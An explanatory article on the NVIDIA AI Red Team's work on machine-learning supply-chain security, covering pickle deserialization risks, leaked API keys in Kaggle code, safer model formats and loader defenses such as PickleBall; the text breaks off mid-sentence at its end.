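# NVIDIA AI Red Team on machine-learning supply-chain and research-code security

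## The team, the supply chain and why loading a model can run code

The NVIDIA AI Red Team attacks the chipmaker's own machine-learning systems to find their weaknesses before an outsider does. According to NVIDIA's introduction to the team, its members are data scientists and offensive security professionals, who break into systems with the owner's permission. They assess whole development pipelines, from the collection of training data to the server that runs the finished model, and look for technical flaws, behaviour that could damage the company's reputation and breaches of rules it has to follow. Some of the team's public work covers the code, passwords and files that researchers write, download and share early in that pipeline, while a model is still an experiment.

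Joseph Lucas, a Principal Offensive Security Researcher at NVIDIA who earlier served at US Cyber Command, wrote much of that work. According to his NVIDIA profile, he also founded and chairs the Security Committee of NumFOCUS, a non-profit that sponsors scientific packages such as NumPy and pandas, and sits on the Security Council of Jupyter, whose notebooks many researchers use to write code. NumFOCUS set up the committee in August 2023 to write security guidelines for the projects it sponsors. That month, Lucas's team told Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, that public code on the site contained working passwords and keys.

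### The supply chain of one small project

The machine-learning supply chain is the code, packages, datasets, pretrained models and accounts that a project takes from others or passes on. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so most people start from someone else's. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1.8 million models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them.

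A Jupyter notebook is a document in which a user writes code in short blocks and sees the result under each. A server program, on the user's own machine or a shared one, runs the code. People often start that server with options that turn off the password check, which lets anyone who can reach it over the network run code on the machine. NVIDIA also notes that MLflow, which keeps records of experiments, has no authentication by default, and that TensorBoard, which plots the progress of training, has none at all. NVIDIA's *Evaluating the Security of Jupyter Environments* introduces jupysec, an extension that checks a Jupyter installation against almost 100 rules. The team wrote it because it met Jupyter so often in its assessments.

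The student then installs packages from PyPI, the public index of Python software. Each package is code written by a stranger and runs with her permissions. If she types `mathplotlib` instead of `matplotlib`, she may get a package that an attacker registered under the misspelt name, a trick called typosquatting. An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can also put malicious code in the real package, so she can be attacked even if she types the name correctly.

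Next she downloads a model that already recognises common objects, so she only has to teach it about birds. An attacker can publish a harmful model under a name similar to a well-known one, or break into the publisher's account and replace a good file. Researchers have found models on Hugging Face with hidden code that collected details of the victim's machine, stole credentials or opened a reverse shell, a connection through which the attacker can run commands on the victim's computer.

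She pays for a commercial language model to write captions for the pictures, and she pastes her API key into the notebook. An API key is a string of characters that gives access to a service, and usually any use of it is charged to the key's owner. Anyone who can read the notebook can now use her account without needing any malicious software. If she deletes the line later, the key will still be in every earlier saved version that contained it.

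At the end she saves her bird model and sends it to a colleague, who loads it, so she is now a supplier herself. If an attacker got into her machine at any earlier step, the file may pass the attack to her colleague, and someone with access to the shared folder can alter the file on the way. An attack through one entry point can also open another, because code that runs on her machine can read the key in her notebook. In 2023 the NVIDIA team theorized that researchers overlook their place in this chain because they seldom run production services and so do not think of themselves as targets. However, source code is weak evidence of what the people who wrote it believed about their risks.

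### What Python does when it loads a pickle

Opening a file, as the student's colleague wanted to do, can be dangerous because of how Python stores objects. Serialization writes an object, such as a trained model, to a file, and deserialization rebuilds the object from that file. Python's built-in format for this is pickle.

A pickle file is a list of instructions for the pickle machine, a very small computer that Python simulates when it loads the file. The machine works on a stack, a pile of values that instructions add to and take from. It has no loops or conditions, so it runs each instruction once, in order, until it reaches STOP and returns the value on top of the stack. To rebuild the pair (1, 2), for example, it pushes 1, pushes 2, joins the top two values into a pair and stops. Python includes a tool, `pickletools`, that prints these instructions without running them.

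Pickle can store numbers and text directly, but a model also contains objects whose types are defined by a library. Pickle stores the name of a function or class, not its code, so the loading program has to import whatever has that name. Kellas and colleagues describe the instructions that matter. GLOBAL imports a function or class by name and puts it on the stack. REDUCE takes a function and its arguments from the stack, calls the function and puts the result in their place. BUILD changes the attributes of an existing object. A library can use these instructions to have its own function called at load time, such as one that reads a list of weights and turns it into a tensor, the grid of numbers that stores what a model has learned.

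Any Python class may define a method called `__reduce__`, which returns a function and a set of arguments. When Python saves an object, it runs this method and writes the function and arguments into the file. When someone loads the file, Python calls that function with those arguments. The format doesn't require the function to have anything to do with rebuilding the object, so the person who saves the file chooses which function runs on the loader's machine.

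A harmless example takes a few lines:

```python
import pickle

class Greeting:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (print, ("hello",))

with open("greeting.pkl", "wb") as f:
    pickle.dump(Greeting(), f)

with open("greeting.pkl", "rb") as f:
    pickle.load(f)    # the word "hello" appears on the screen
```

Written by hand in the oldest, text-based version of the format, an equivalent file comes to six instructions:

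| In the file | Instruction | What the pickle machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cbuiltins`, `print` | GLOBAL | imports Python's `print` function | `print` |
| `(` | MARK | marks the start of a group | `print`, mark |
| `S'hello'` | STRING | adds the text | `print`, mark, `'hello'` |
| `t` | TUPLE | turns everything above the mark into a list of arguments | `print`, `('hello',)` |
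| `R` | REDUCE | calls `print` with the argument, and the message appears | `None` |
| `.` | STOP | ends and returns the top value | empty |

The colleague doesn't need a copy of the `Greeting` class, because the file doesn't refer to it. He doesn't have to use the loaded object either, because the message appears during loading. Python's official manual page for *pickle* opens with the warning "Only unpickle data you trust." It gives a similar example that calls `os.system`, which passes a command to the operating system. The command in the example only prints a greeting, but a different one could delete files or send them elsewhere.

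To avoid notice, an attacker can add such a call to the pickle of a genuine model, so that the victim still gets a working model. *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, also points out that the danger is limited because the attacker's code runs in an environment its author has never seen, where a sandbox, a firewall or limited permissions may keep it from doing much. The attacker must also get the file to the victim, which is why the supply chain matters so much to this flaw.

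Code can use the pickle format without calling the `pickle` module directly. NumPy, the standard package for numerical arrays, stores plain numbers directly but uses pickle for arrays of arbitrary Python objects, which it loads if `allow_pickle=True` is set. The `read_pickle` function in pandas, a package for tables, loads pickle files, and joblib, a common way of saving smaller models, builds its files on pickle. Pickle is easier to miss in PyTorch, the most widely used library for training neural networks. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, `torch.save` produces a ZIP archive, usually with the ending `.pt` or `.pth`. The archive stores the raw numbers in separate files and the instructions for putting the model back together in a pickle file called `data.pkl`.

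*DITTO* (2026), a paper on scanning model files, classifies a model as pickle-based if Python must interpret at least one pickle to load it, regardless of the file format around the pickle. The loading library finds the pickle inside the archive, Python's pickle interpreter runs it, and the resulting objects form the model. PyTorch's security policy therefore states that "Pytorch models are programs."

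### What the alternatives permit at load time

To stop a model file from running harmful code when it loads, developers can either keep pickle and restrict what its instructions may do or switch to a format with no such instructions.

PyTorch's weights-only loader still uses pickle and runs the instructions in the file, but it imports nothing on demand and allows only the functions and classes needed to rebuild ordinary tensors and a few simple types. These include `Parameter`, which wraps a model's weights, and the dictionary types `OrderedDict` and `Counter`. The greeting file would stop with an error at its first instruction because `print` is not on the list. PyTorch has used this loader by default since version 2.6. Users can add names they trust to the list or switch the restriction off with `weights_only=False`. Some libraries switch it off for the user. Kellas and colleagues found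 that flair, a package for analysing text, does this because its own models need functions outside the list.

The protection also depends on how well it is implemented. PyTorch's developers do not claim that it stops a file from exhausting the machine's memory, and they concede that a file might still corrupt memory. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-41* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a way to run commands through the restricted loader itself in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw.

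Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022, removes the instructions. Under Hugging Face's specification, the first eight bytes of a file give the length of a header. The header, written in the common text format JSON, lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position. The rest of the file contains the numbers. The loader reads the header and copies or maps the numbers from the stated positions, and the format gives the file no way to name a function. The file holds only weights, so the code that uses them has to come from somewhere else, and the user has to trust that source separately.

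Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023), in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, examined the safetensors library for Hugging Face and two other users of the format. Two consultants spent a week on it and reported ten findings, none of high severity. The most notable was that the library did not check whether the file ended where the last tensor did. An attacker could append other data to make a file valid in two formats, and two programs could then load different models from it. The consultants also found that the tool for converting PyTorch files to safetensors loaded them as ordinary pickles, so converting a suspect file to make it safe would run any code in it. Neither problem lets a safetensors file run code by itself. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) calls the format the default for distributing models on the company's site and reports work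 with PyTorch's developers on using it inside PyTorch.

ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) stores more than safetensors does. An ONNX file contains the weights and describes the model's calculation as a network of standard operations, such as multiplying two matrices. A separate program, the runtime, carries out the operations. A model may call for an operation outside the standard set, but ONNX Runtime's *Custom operators* shows that the application must then register a compiled library that contains it. Because the file only names the operation and the code comes from the user's own software, an ONNX file gives an attacker much less opportunity to run code than a pickle file does.

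An ONNX file can point to other files. Large models often keep their weights in separate files, which the main file lists by relative path. ONNX's *External Data Security*, a document for the format's maintainers, describes how attackers can abuse this. A path can lead outside the model's folder, or a link that looks like a weights file can lead to a private one, so that loading the model reads data its user never meant to share. ONNX now resolves each path, rejects links and compares the requested length with the file's real size. The maintainers were still closing gaps in 2026, when OSV's *CVE-2026-34447* (2026) recorded a flaw of this type in versions before 1.21.0. (A CVE is an entry in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue, which gives each known software flaw an identifier.) Such flaws can expose private data, but they are less serious than flaws that let an attacker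 run any program.

In its 2023 analysis, NVIDIA recommended moving to ONNX and similar formats. For those who have to keep pickle, it advised an integrity check that works without deserialization, because a check that loads the file first comes too late to stop malicious code from running. The team's introduction proposes letting researchers use pickle during development and blocking it everywhere else, with a conversion to a format like ONNX in between. No file format can guarantee that the weights are the right ones. A secretly altered model loads normally from safetensors, and detecting the change takes other means, such as a publisher's signature on the files.

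### Kinds of evidence

Loading a pickle can run code. Measurements are needed to establish how often researchers expose themselves to this risk and how often attackers exploit it, and the published evidence varies in what it can support.

Lucas's Kaggle study was an automated scan that relied largely on static analysis, which checks source code for risky patterns without running it. Such a tool can count the notebooks that load a pickle, but it cannot tell whether the file came from an attacker or was saved earlier by the same notebook. NVIDIA thought only a subset of the findings were likely to be exploitable. The Jupyter Security Working Group ran into the same difficulty at a later event that Lucas helped to organize. Scanners that have not been tuned to a project raise many false alarms, according to 2i2c's *Report from the Jupyter Security Working Group security tooling sprint*. A scan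 for credentials can be more conclusive, because the tool can confirm a live exposure by checking whether a key still works with the service that issued it.

Later surveys of model-sharing sites measure which formats people publish and download, which helps in estimating exposure but not harm. Case reports of leaked keys and malicious uploads show that harm occurs outside the laboratory, but not how often, because investigators can only report the cases they catch.

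A working demonstration, such as the file that prints "hello", proves that a mechanism works under the conditions its makers arranged. Several of the NVIDIA team's posts are demonstrations, including one on canaries, which are decoys that raise an alert when someone touches them. One success is enough to prove that a mechanism can work, but it doesn't show how often that happens in practice, so the detail to examine in an attack demonstration is how much access the attacker needed beforehand.

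## What a scan of 3.5 million Kaggle files found

Kaggle users can write a notebook in the browser, run it on Kaggle's computers and publish it for others to copy. In 2023 Kaggle released Meta Kaggle Code, an archive of about 140 GB of this code. Joseph Lucas's team searched it for security weaknesses to learn how careful researchers were and how a company's security staff could help them. NVIDIA published the results that October as *Analyzing the Security of Machine Learning Research Code*.

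### How the team searched the code

The team excluded R code and kept about 3.5 million Python files and notebooks that users had run on Kaggle between April 2020 and August 2023. It reviewed some of the code manually but did most of the searching with two free programs, TruffleHog and Semgrep.

TruffleHog looks for credentials by first searching for text in the format of a known type of key. Such text may be a made-up example or a cancelled key, so TruffleHog then tests it. As Leon explains in *How TruffleHog Verifies Secrets*, it sends a harmless request to the service that issued the key, such as a request for the account's basic profile, and works out from the reply whether the key is valid. The right test differs by service. One service returns an error for a valid key whose owner has reached a usage limit, while another reports success for almost any request and shows whether the key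 is valid only in the body of the reply. NVIDIA kept only the keys that passed this test and counted each one once, however many files it appeared in.

Semgrep is a static analysis tool that compares source code with rules, each describing a risky pattern. It could not read notebooks, so the team first converted them to Python files. The team applied 162 rules, some from Semgrep's default Python set and the rest from a set maintained by Trail of Bits, which includes rules for machine-learning libraries. The team dropped one rule, about how PyTorch handles memory, because it found no direct way to exploit the pattern and no evidence that anyone had.

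### Working keys in public code

The team found over 140 different keys that still worked, for services including OpenAI, GitHub and Amazon Web Services (AWS). Some could also reveal the owner's email address, which an attacker could use for phishing. NVIDIA reported the keys to Kaggle on 24 August 2023, and Kaggle took steps to reduce the risk. This is the study's firmest result because TruffleHog had confirmed that each key gave access to an account.

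The 140 keys in 3.5 million files work out to 4 per 100,000 files. The real number of leaked keys was almost certainly higher, because TruffleHog recognises only the types of key that someone has written a detector for. Basak, Cox and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools*, ran a version from around the time of the scan on 818 GitHub repositories whose secrets they already knew. TruffleHog found 52% of the distinct secrets and only 33% of the API keys, partly because of missing detectors and faulty search patterns. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, compared a newer TruffleHog with two other scanners, one of them Mishra's own. TruffleHog had the narrowest coverage, but the comparison used only ten types of credential, too few for the differences to be statistically significant.

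A working key can also fail the live test because of a network fault or a change in the service's interface. The team's count excludes leaked keys that their owners had cancelled before the scan. The archive also lacks the results that appear under each block of code, according to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), a paper on a code-writing language model whose training data included the same archive. GitGuardian's *How to Handle Secrets in Jupyter Notebooks* warns that these results can contain a secret even if the code looks clean. For example, a notebook might read a key from a safe place and then print it.

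The number of files is also a poor guide to how many separate pieces of work the team examined. According to Packt's *Kaggle Code*, Kaggle creates a new version when a user saves a notebook, so one notebook may account for many of the 3.5 million files. The team counted each key once but did not merge the versions. *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025), a later analysis of the archive, counted about 1.49 million notebooks but 5.36 million versions, or 3.6 per notebook. The StarCoder 2 developers, who also analyzed the archive later, began with 3.6 million notebooks and had 580,000 left after removing near-copies and notebooks that were broken or very short.

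| What the 140 keys are divided by | Number | Keys per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All files in the NVIDIA scan | 3.5 million | 4 |
| Estimated notebooks, at 3.6 versions each | about 970,000 | 14 |
| Notebooks left after the StarCoder 2 clean-up | 580,000 | 24 |

The two higher rates are rough, because the archive grew between the studies and near-copies include notebooks that one user took from another. None of the three rates is the share of notebooks that contained a key, since the same key can appear in several notebooks. For comparison, Zimmermann ran TruffleHog with the same setting on 22.2 million public projects at general coding sites and found about 40 working secrets per 100,000 (*Thousands of Live Secrets Found Across Four Cloud Development Environments*). The scans were years apart, but they provide no evidence that machine-learning code on Kaggle leaked more than other public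 code.

### Loading files that can run code

The most common weakness was insecure deserialization, mostly through pickle. Pickle was among the 50 most imported modules, with almost 5,000 imports. The team also found over 45,000 places where code loaded pickle files through pandas, joblib or NumPy. If each was in a different file, that would be about 1.3% of the files.

By contrast, users imported ONNX directly nine times. This comparison exaggerates the preference for pickle as a way of saving models, because pickle can store almost any Python object, including a table of prepared data, while ONNX stores models. PyTorch can also export a model to ONNX without the user importing the `onnx` package.

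NVIDIA gives one user's code as an example:

```python
feature = np.load(feature_dir + fileName + '.npy', allow_pickle=True)
```

The setting `allow_pickle=True` lets NumPy load a file that contains a pickle. According to Trail of Bits' *Secure your machine learning with Semgrep*, NumPy used to allow this by default, but its developers turned it off by default after someone reported the danger as CVE-2019-6446. The user in this example ran the line in a loop, building each path from a folder and a file name. An attacker who could place one harmful file among those the loop opened would not need to know which of them mattered to the user.

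Semgrep finds such a line from its text. The Trail of Bits rule looks for a call to `numpy.load` with `allow_pickle` set to `True` or a positive number, which Python treats the same way. A match is good evidence that the program will accept a pickle, but the rule does not check where the file comes from.

The team found no case in which a user loaded a model or other serialized object from a source that an attacker could easily take over or alter in transit. It also checked the web addresses in the code against Google's Safe Browsing service, which lists known harmful sites, and found none flagged for malware or scams. These findings make it less likely that many of the 45,000 loads were open to attack at the time, though they do not rule out a harmful file uploaded to a trustworthy site.

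Other tests of Semgrep also give reason to treat its totals with caution. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) ran it on C and C++ code with known flaws and on the repaired versions. Semgrep flagged 46.5% of the flawed cases and 47.9% of the repaired ones, so its alerts did not distinguish the two. It did much better in *PyFlow* (2026), on a benchmark of 240 short Python programs, half of them with a planted flaw. It found 65.8% of the flaws, and 83.2% of its reports were correct. Kaggle notebooks are also in Python, but they are longer and messier than programs written for a test, and nobody has labelled their flaws. *SecDrift* (2026), a study of AI-generated code, treats Semgrep alerts as clues in the program's text that do not establish whether the code is exploitable.

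The choice of rules also affects how the risks rank. NVIDIA acknowledges that more rules about deserialization would produce more findings about it. Trail of Bits announced 11 rules for machine-learning libraries, and five of them check for ways that loading or receiving an object could run code. A different set of rules could have ranked another weakness first, though deserialization may well be the most common one in research code.

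The other alerts included many for the pandas function `read_html`, which extracts tables from web pages. A malicious page might make the underlying software open private files. Semgrep also flagged the use of `http` addresses instead of `https`, because without encryption someone on the network can read or change the traffic.

### Misspelt packages and missing tests

Some notebooks tried to import `panda` or `mathplotlib`, misspellings of `pandas` and `matplotlib`. The mistake is usually harmless at first, because Python finds no installed package with that name and stops with an error. But if the user then tries to install `mathplotlib`, an attacker may have published a malicious package under that name, a tactic called typosquatting. The package can run code during installation, before the user imports anything. NVIDIA does not say how many such mistakes it found and does not report that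 any of them led to an infection.

The team also looked for adversarial testing, in which developers try to fool their own model with altered inputs, such as a picture with changes too small for a person to notice. It found no imports of the common libraries for this, including Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, Counterfit, TextAttack and CleverHans. It found one import of PyDP, which helps protect the privacy of people in the data, and 34 of Fairlearn, which helps developers check whether a model treats groups of people fairly.

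A missing import is weak evidence of a missing test, because a programmer can write a simple adversarial test without a special library. Competitors also have little reason to run one if Kaggle scores only their accuracy, and NVIDIA names the scoring as a possible cause. A later study by Bönisch and Losaria, which uses data up to June 2025, does list TextAttack among the packages in competition code.

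### Whether Kaggle code represents research code

The findings may not apply to machine-learning research elsewhere, because Kaggle differs from the places where most of it happens. Kaggle code ran in temporary environments isolated from users' own machines, so a harmful pickle could have done little damage there. Kaggle competitions usually supply the data, whereas other researchers have to find it and decide whether to trust it. Many Kaggle users are also learners. Bönisch and Losaria report that the most upvoted Python notebook belongs to a tutorial series for beginners.

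NVIDIA accepts much of this and expected code on GitHub to look safer, but it argues that people reuse code and keep the habits they form during research. The team also ran a similar analysis of over 300 highly ranked machine-learning repositories on GitHub and again found credentials in the code, along with the full range of other weaknesses. These weaknesses are therefore not limited to Kaggle, but NVIDIA published no counts from the GitHub analysis, so readers cannot tell whether they were as common there.

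Isolation limits what a harmful file can reach, but a leaked AWS key works from any computer. The finding about credentials therefore matters outside Kaggle even if the rest of the objection is right.

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) offers some support from another setting. It used Semgrep to scan code from sites where people share models, and insecure deserialization was again one of the two main categories of finding. The other was injection, in which an attacker gets a program to treat data as commands. Because both studies used Semgrep, they may have missed the same kinds of problems.

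The evidence is weaker for NVIDIA's theory that researchers do not see themselves as targets. The team also suggests that researchers prioritize fast experiments and that Kaggle's isolation may make them even more careless. The study included no interviews or survey that could test these explanations. It also pools more than three years of code without reporting a trend, so readers cannot tell whether habits were improving.

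Other explanations fit the same data. Trail of Bits notes that many libraries use pickle internally, so even developers who know about security can end up using it. Users may also trust what a product's makers tell them, since *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that security claims in documentation strongly influence how safe people feel when they load a shared model. If either explanation is right, changing defaults and documentation would help more than telling researchers they are targets.

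### Tools for researchers

The NVIDIA team has also released tools that let researchers check their own work: jupysec, which examines the settings of a Jupyter installation, and lintML, which examines their code.

Jupyter's settings are hard to check by hand because they may be spread over a dozen files and command-line options. For example, one setting controls whether the server accepts requests from other computers, and another controls whether it blocks a malicious web page from sending it code through the user's browser. *JupyterLab Security Utilities*, the extension's page, lists further checks, including whether the server requires a token (a kind of password) and whether any programs run automatically at startup. When the user clicks a button in JupyterLab, the extension reports each suspicious line with its location, the reason for concern and a suggested fix.

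Jupysec leaves the fix to the user because an automatic change could easily break the installation. Some warnings will be false alarms, since jupysec cannot distinguish a startup script that connects the user to remote storage for convenience from one that sends private data to an attacker.

A notebook session can be unsafe even when its settings are correct. In the 2023 talk *Jupysec*, Lucas showed a notebook that set a storage address to `s3://good_bucket`. When he displayed the address two steps later, it had changed to `s3://evil_bucket`. NVIDIA explains that an attacker with enough access can connect a second program to a running notebook and change its variables, functions or imported packages.

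*Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem* (2025) independently supports concentrating on the software around notebooks. It found no security flaws in the notebook documents it studied but did find them in the software that runs notebooks. It also found that developers had sometimes deliberately relaxed security controls to make the software easier to set up.

Lucas wrote lintML for research code that has not yet reached the checks a company applies to its products. According to *lintML*, the tool's package page, it looks for working credentials in plain text, unsafe loading of files, saving in unsafe formats and the use of untrustworthy material. It runs TruffleHog and Semgrep in Docker containers, which package a program with everything it needs, and converts notebooks for Semgrep as the Kaggle study did. The user gives it a folder and gets back a summary or, on request, a detailed report.

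According to lintML's package page, every rule represents a real, exploitable vulnerability. This seems inconsistent with the Kaggle study, in which NVIDIA used the same two scanners but thought only some of the findings were likely to be exploitable. The difference is partly due to settings, because lintML applies the study's two sets of rules only when users request them.

The project seems to have stopped soon after it began. Ecosyste.ms' *lintML*, an entry in an index of open-source software, shows that Lucas created the code repository on 7 September 2023 and that the last change came five days later. Snyk's *lintml* dates version 0.0.5 to 11 September, and it was still the latest version in October 2026. Two planned checks, for training without varied data and for insecure services, remain unfinished. Few people use the tool. Ecosyste.ms' *lintml* recorded 35 downloads in a month in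 2025. A researcher who wants the tool's checks today would do better to run TruffleHog and Semgrep directly.

### What NVIDIA recommends for each risk

NVIDIA wants security measures to slow researchers down as little as possible. The study did not test whether its recommendations work, so they are based on the team's experience and general security practice.

The NVIDIA AI Red Team recommends keeping keys out of code. A program can ask the user for a key when it starts, or read it from a secrets manager, a protected store for passwords and keys. Better still, a service can issue a token that expires soon, so that a leaked copy quickly becomes useless. Keys can also leak through history and logs, as the team demonstrated in a talk at JupyterCon 2023. PyVideo's *Post exploitation in Jupyter Environments* says the talk covers what attackers do once they are inside a Jupyter system.

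NVIDIA also recommends a pre-commit hook, a check that runs on the user's machine before the version-control system Git records a change. TruffleHog can serve as one and would catch many keys before they reached GitHub, but it would not have helped someone who typed and saved a key in Kaggle's browser editor. According to the lintML page, many research projects also do not use Git until late in their development.

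NVIDIA recommends protocol buffers (a compact format for structured data), ONNX and integrity checks to protect against harmful model files. To guard against misspelt package names, a company can keep its own store of approved packages and datasets, or intercept each import and check the name before Python loads anything. NVIDIA admits that this may slow researchers down. It also recommends short-lived work environments on a separate part of the network, to limit the damage if a harmful file or package gets through.

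Adversarial attacks need a different remedy, because a model can be easy to fool even if its code has no security flaws. NVIDIA suggests training models on altered inputs and measuring robustness alongside accuracy. Companies that sponsor a Kaggle competition could add such inputs to the test data, so that competitors have a reason to defend against them.

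## Later evidence on leaked keys, pickle files and model loaders

The newest code in the Kaggle scan dates from August 2023. Since then, security companies have searched much larger collections for leaked keys, and academic researchers have measured how many popular models still come as pickle files. Both risks have persisted, though the large numbers reported for leaked keys are harder to interpret than they seem.

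### Leaked keys in 2025 and 2026

Three recent counts of leaked keys come from GitGuardian, Wiz and Truffle Security. All three companies sell tools that find such keys, so they benefit when customers worry about leaks.

GitGuardian searches public GitHub commits (saved sets of changes) for secrets. In 2025 it found 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services, 81% more than in 2024. Part of the rise is due to growth in the number of public commits, which rose by 43% to about 1.94 billion, but leaks of AI secrets per commit also rose by about 27%. Leaks of all kinds rose by 34% to 28.65 million but fell by about 6% per commit.

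These totals probably include many keys that no longer work. In configuration files for connecting AI models to outside tools, GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets, of which only 2,117 were valid. But when GitGuardian retested leaked credentials that had worked in 2022, over 64% still worked in January 2026.

Wiz's *Exposure Report*, published in November 2025, covered a much smaller group, the private companies on the Forbes AI 50 list. Wiz reported that 65% of those with a presence on GitHub, at most 32 companies, had leaked at least one secret that Wiz confirmed. It searched further than an ordinary scan, through old versions, deleted copies, the logs of automated jobs and the personal projects of people it identified as staff. One company leaked a secret even though it had no public code of its own. At another, a Hugging Face token in a deleted copy gave access to about 1,000 private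 models.

An earlier Wiz report, *Leaking Secrets in the Age of AI*, is more directly relevant to research code. It describes a month-long search of thousands of public repositories that found hundreds of working secrets. Notebooks contained far more of them than any other file type, most often Hugging Face keys. Some were in the output below the code, including a key that one developer had loaded safely and then displayed.

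Wiz chose repositories for their recent activity but has not fully explained the selection, and it says the project was not a systematic study. The ranking also depends on how many notebooks were in the sample. The findings are good evidence that notebooks leak keys in practice, but they don't show how likely any one notebook is to leak a key.

Truffle Security makes TruffleHog, the scanner NVIDIA used on the Kaggle code. In 2026 the company ran it on the public datasets on Hugging Face, 7.6 petabytes in 186.9 million files. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* reports 221,303 different working credentials in 6,003 of roughly 815,000 datasets (fewer than 1%), although the scan finished cleanly on only about 670,000. The credentials included 11,496 keys for AI providers and 237 Hugging Face tokens with permission to change files, which an attacker could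 use to replace a model or dataset that other people download.

Other people had leaked most of these keys elsewhere, and the datasets' publishers collected them along with public code and web pages, so the keys are little evidence of how careful the publishers were. Of the Hugging Face tokens that Truffle Security could trace, about 700 arrived this way and 63 came from owners who had uploaded their own. Copying then spread the keys further. One key that someone pasted into a chatbot conversation ended up in 1,131 datasets. Deleting the original would leave the copies in place, so the owner has to revoke the key.

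The 140 or so keys on Kaggle and these later figures do not form a trend. NVIDIA counted working keys in code that had accumulated over three years on one site. GitGuardian counts new leaks in a single year, apparently whether or not the keys work, and Wiz's 65% is a share of companies. Truffle Security's scan used the same tool and the same live test as NVIDIA's, but its comparison with NVIDIA's depends on the unit. Truffle Security found about 30 times as many keys per file but only about a thirtieth as many per gigabyte, because a single dataset file can hold a huge amount of text.

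GitGuardian's yearly figures come closest to showing a trend, but they would also rise if the company had added detectors for new AI services. The later studies do show that people still publish working keys in large numbers, some of them in notebooks.

### How common pickle still is

Kellas and colleagues measured file formats on Hugging Face at ten points over about two years. They looked at repositories (the folders where publishers keep a model's files) with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025 there were 16,661 such repositories, and 44.9% contained at least one pickle model.

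Users downloaded the repositories with pickle models about 2.1 billion times a month. Publishers often keep the old pickle when they convert a model, so about 1.7 billion of those downloads were from repositories that also offered safetensors. The count does not show which file people loaded, so the figure for repositories with only pickle models, over 400 million downloads a month, is a better guide to exposure. Over 500 of the pickle-only models came from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA.

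The team then checked how many of these models would work with PyTorch's weights-only loader. It took the 1,500 most popular pickle-only repositories and was able to examine 1,426, comparing the functions each file references with the loader's approved list. In 219 repositories (15.4%), the loader could not load at least one model. The rest needed nothing outside the list, so most users of popular pickle models could switch to this loader and still load their models. The sample leaves out less popular models, which may differ.

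### A separate list for each library

The weights-only loader applies one allowlist to every model. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to make a separate allowlist for each library. They reasoned that the library's own code shows what a genuine model needs.

PickleBall starts from the model's expected class, or type of object. If the class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall approves the function that the method returns. Otherwise it approves the class itself. It then does the same for the other classes of object the model may contain. This produces a list of what a file may import and a shorter list of what it may call. A replacement for Python's pickle module enforces both lists.

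The analysis can miss things, because Python lets a program add new kinds of data to an object after creating it. So if a file imports something that is not on the list, PickleBall inserts a harmless placeholder and raises an error only if the program tries to use it. The placeholder allows many genuine models to load even though they carry leftover training records that nobody needs.

The team tested PickleBall on 84 malicious models and 252 benign ones from 16 libraries. A benign model passed if it loaded and gave the same answer on a test task as it did when loaded with ordinary pickle. Two earlier studies had found 82 of the malicious files on Hugging Face, and the team made the other two to get past scanners. It compared PickleBall with the weights-only loader and two scanners. ModelScan searches a file for known dangerous functions, while ModelTracer loads the file and monitors what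 it does.

| Tool | Malicious models stopped (of 84) | Benign models accepted (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 236 |
| ModelTracer | 44 | 252 |
| Weights-only loader | 84 | 157 |
| PickleBall | 84 | 201 |

Both scanners use denylists, so an attacker can evade them with something their makers did not anticipate. ModelTracer, for example, ignores file reads and writes.

PickleBall's advantage over the weights-only loader comes entirely from four libraries: flair, PyAnnote and two versions of the image-recognition software YOLO. The weights-only loader opened none of their 95 models, and PickleBall opened 46. With the other 12 libraries, the weights-only loader opened every model and PickleBall failed on two. Someone who uses only those 12 would therefore gain little from switching to PickleBall.

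The perfect score against malicious models is limited evidence of safety, because all 84 files call functions that a genuine model would not need. Kellas and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could do harm using only approved functions. PickleBall also isn't fully automatic yet, since the team had to edit the source code of five of the libraries by hand before the tool could analyse them.

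### The restricted loader as PyTorch's default

PyTorch (2025) announced the release of PyTorch 2.6, which made the weights-only loader the default, on 29 January 2025, though Kellas and colleagues date it to November 2024. The last measurement on Hugging Face therefore came only about two months after the change, too soon to show whether publishers would adapt their models to it.

PyTorch had warned users about the change since version 2.4. Files that contain only ordinary weights still load, but a file that stores a whole model object now fails unless the user turns the restriction off. *BC-Breaking Change*, mikaylagawarecki's announcement to developers, cited an intern at ByteDance who had sabotaged large training runs, partly by hiding code in checkpoints, the saved copies of a model in training. Because the attacker was an insider, loading files only from colleagues would not have stopped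 the attack.

The flaw in the restricted loader that version 2.6 fixed also affected other software. The developers of vLLM, a program for running language models, tried to fix unsafe loading by turning the restriction on, but according to Averlon's *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw*, this did not work with older versions of PyTorch. Another flaw in the loader, which Debian lists as CVE-2026-24747, allowed a malicious file to corrupt the program's memory and possibly run code. PyTorch (2026) fixed it in version 2.10, released on 21 January 2026.

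*New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* (Cherny, 2026) describes a memory flaw that the security company Cato Networks reported in December 2025. PyTorch closed the report as out of scope, in line with its policy, which does not promise protection against memory corruption. The restriction blocks the easiest attacks, but users still need to keep PyTorch up to date and should avoid files from strangers.

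### Whether a model can have a CVE

A CVE normally directs users to a program that they should update. In September 2025 the NVIDIA team considered whether a model could have one too. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* sorts most proposals for such CVEs into three categories:

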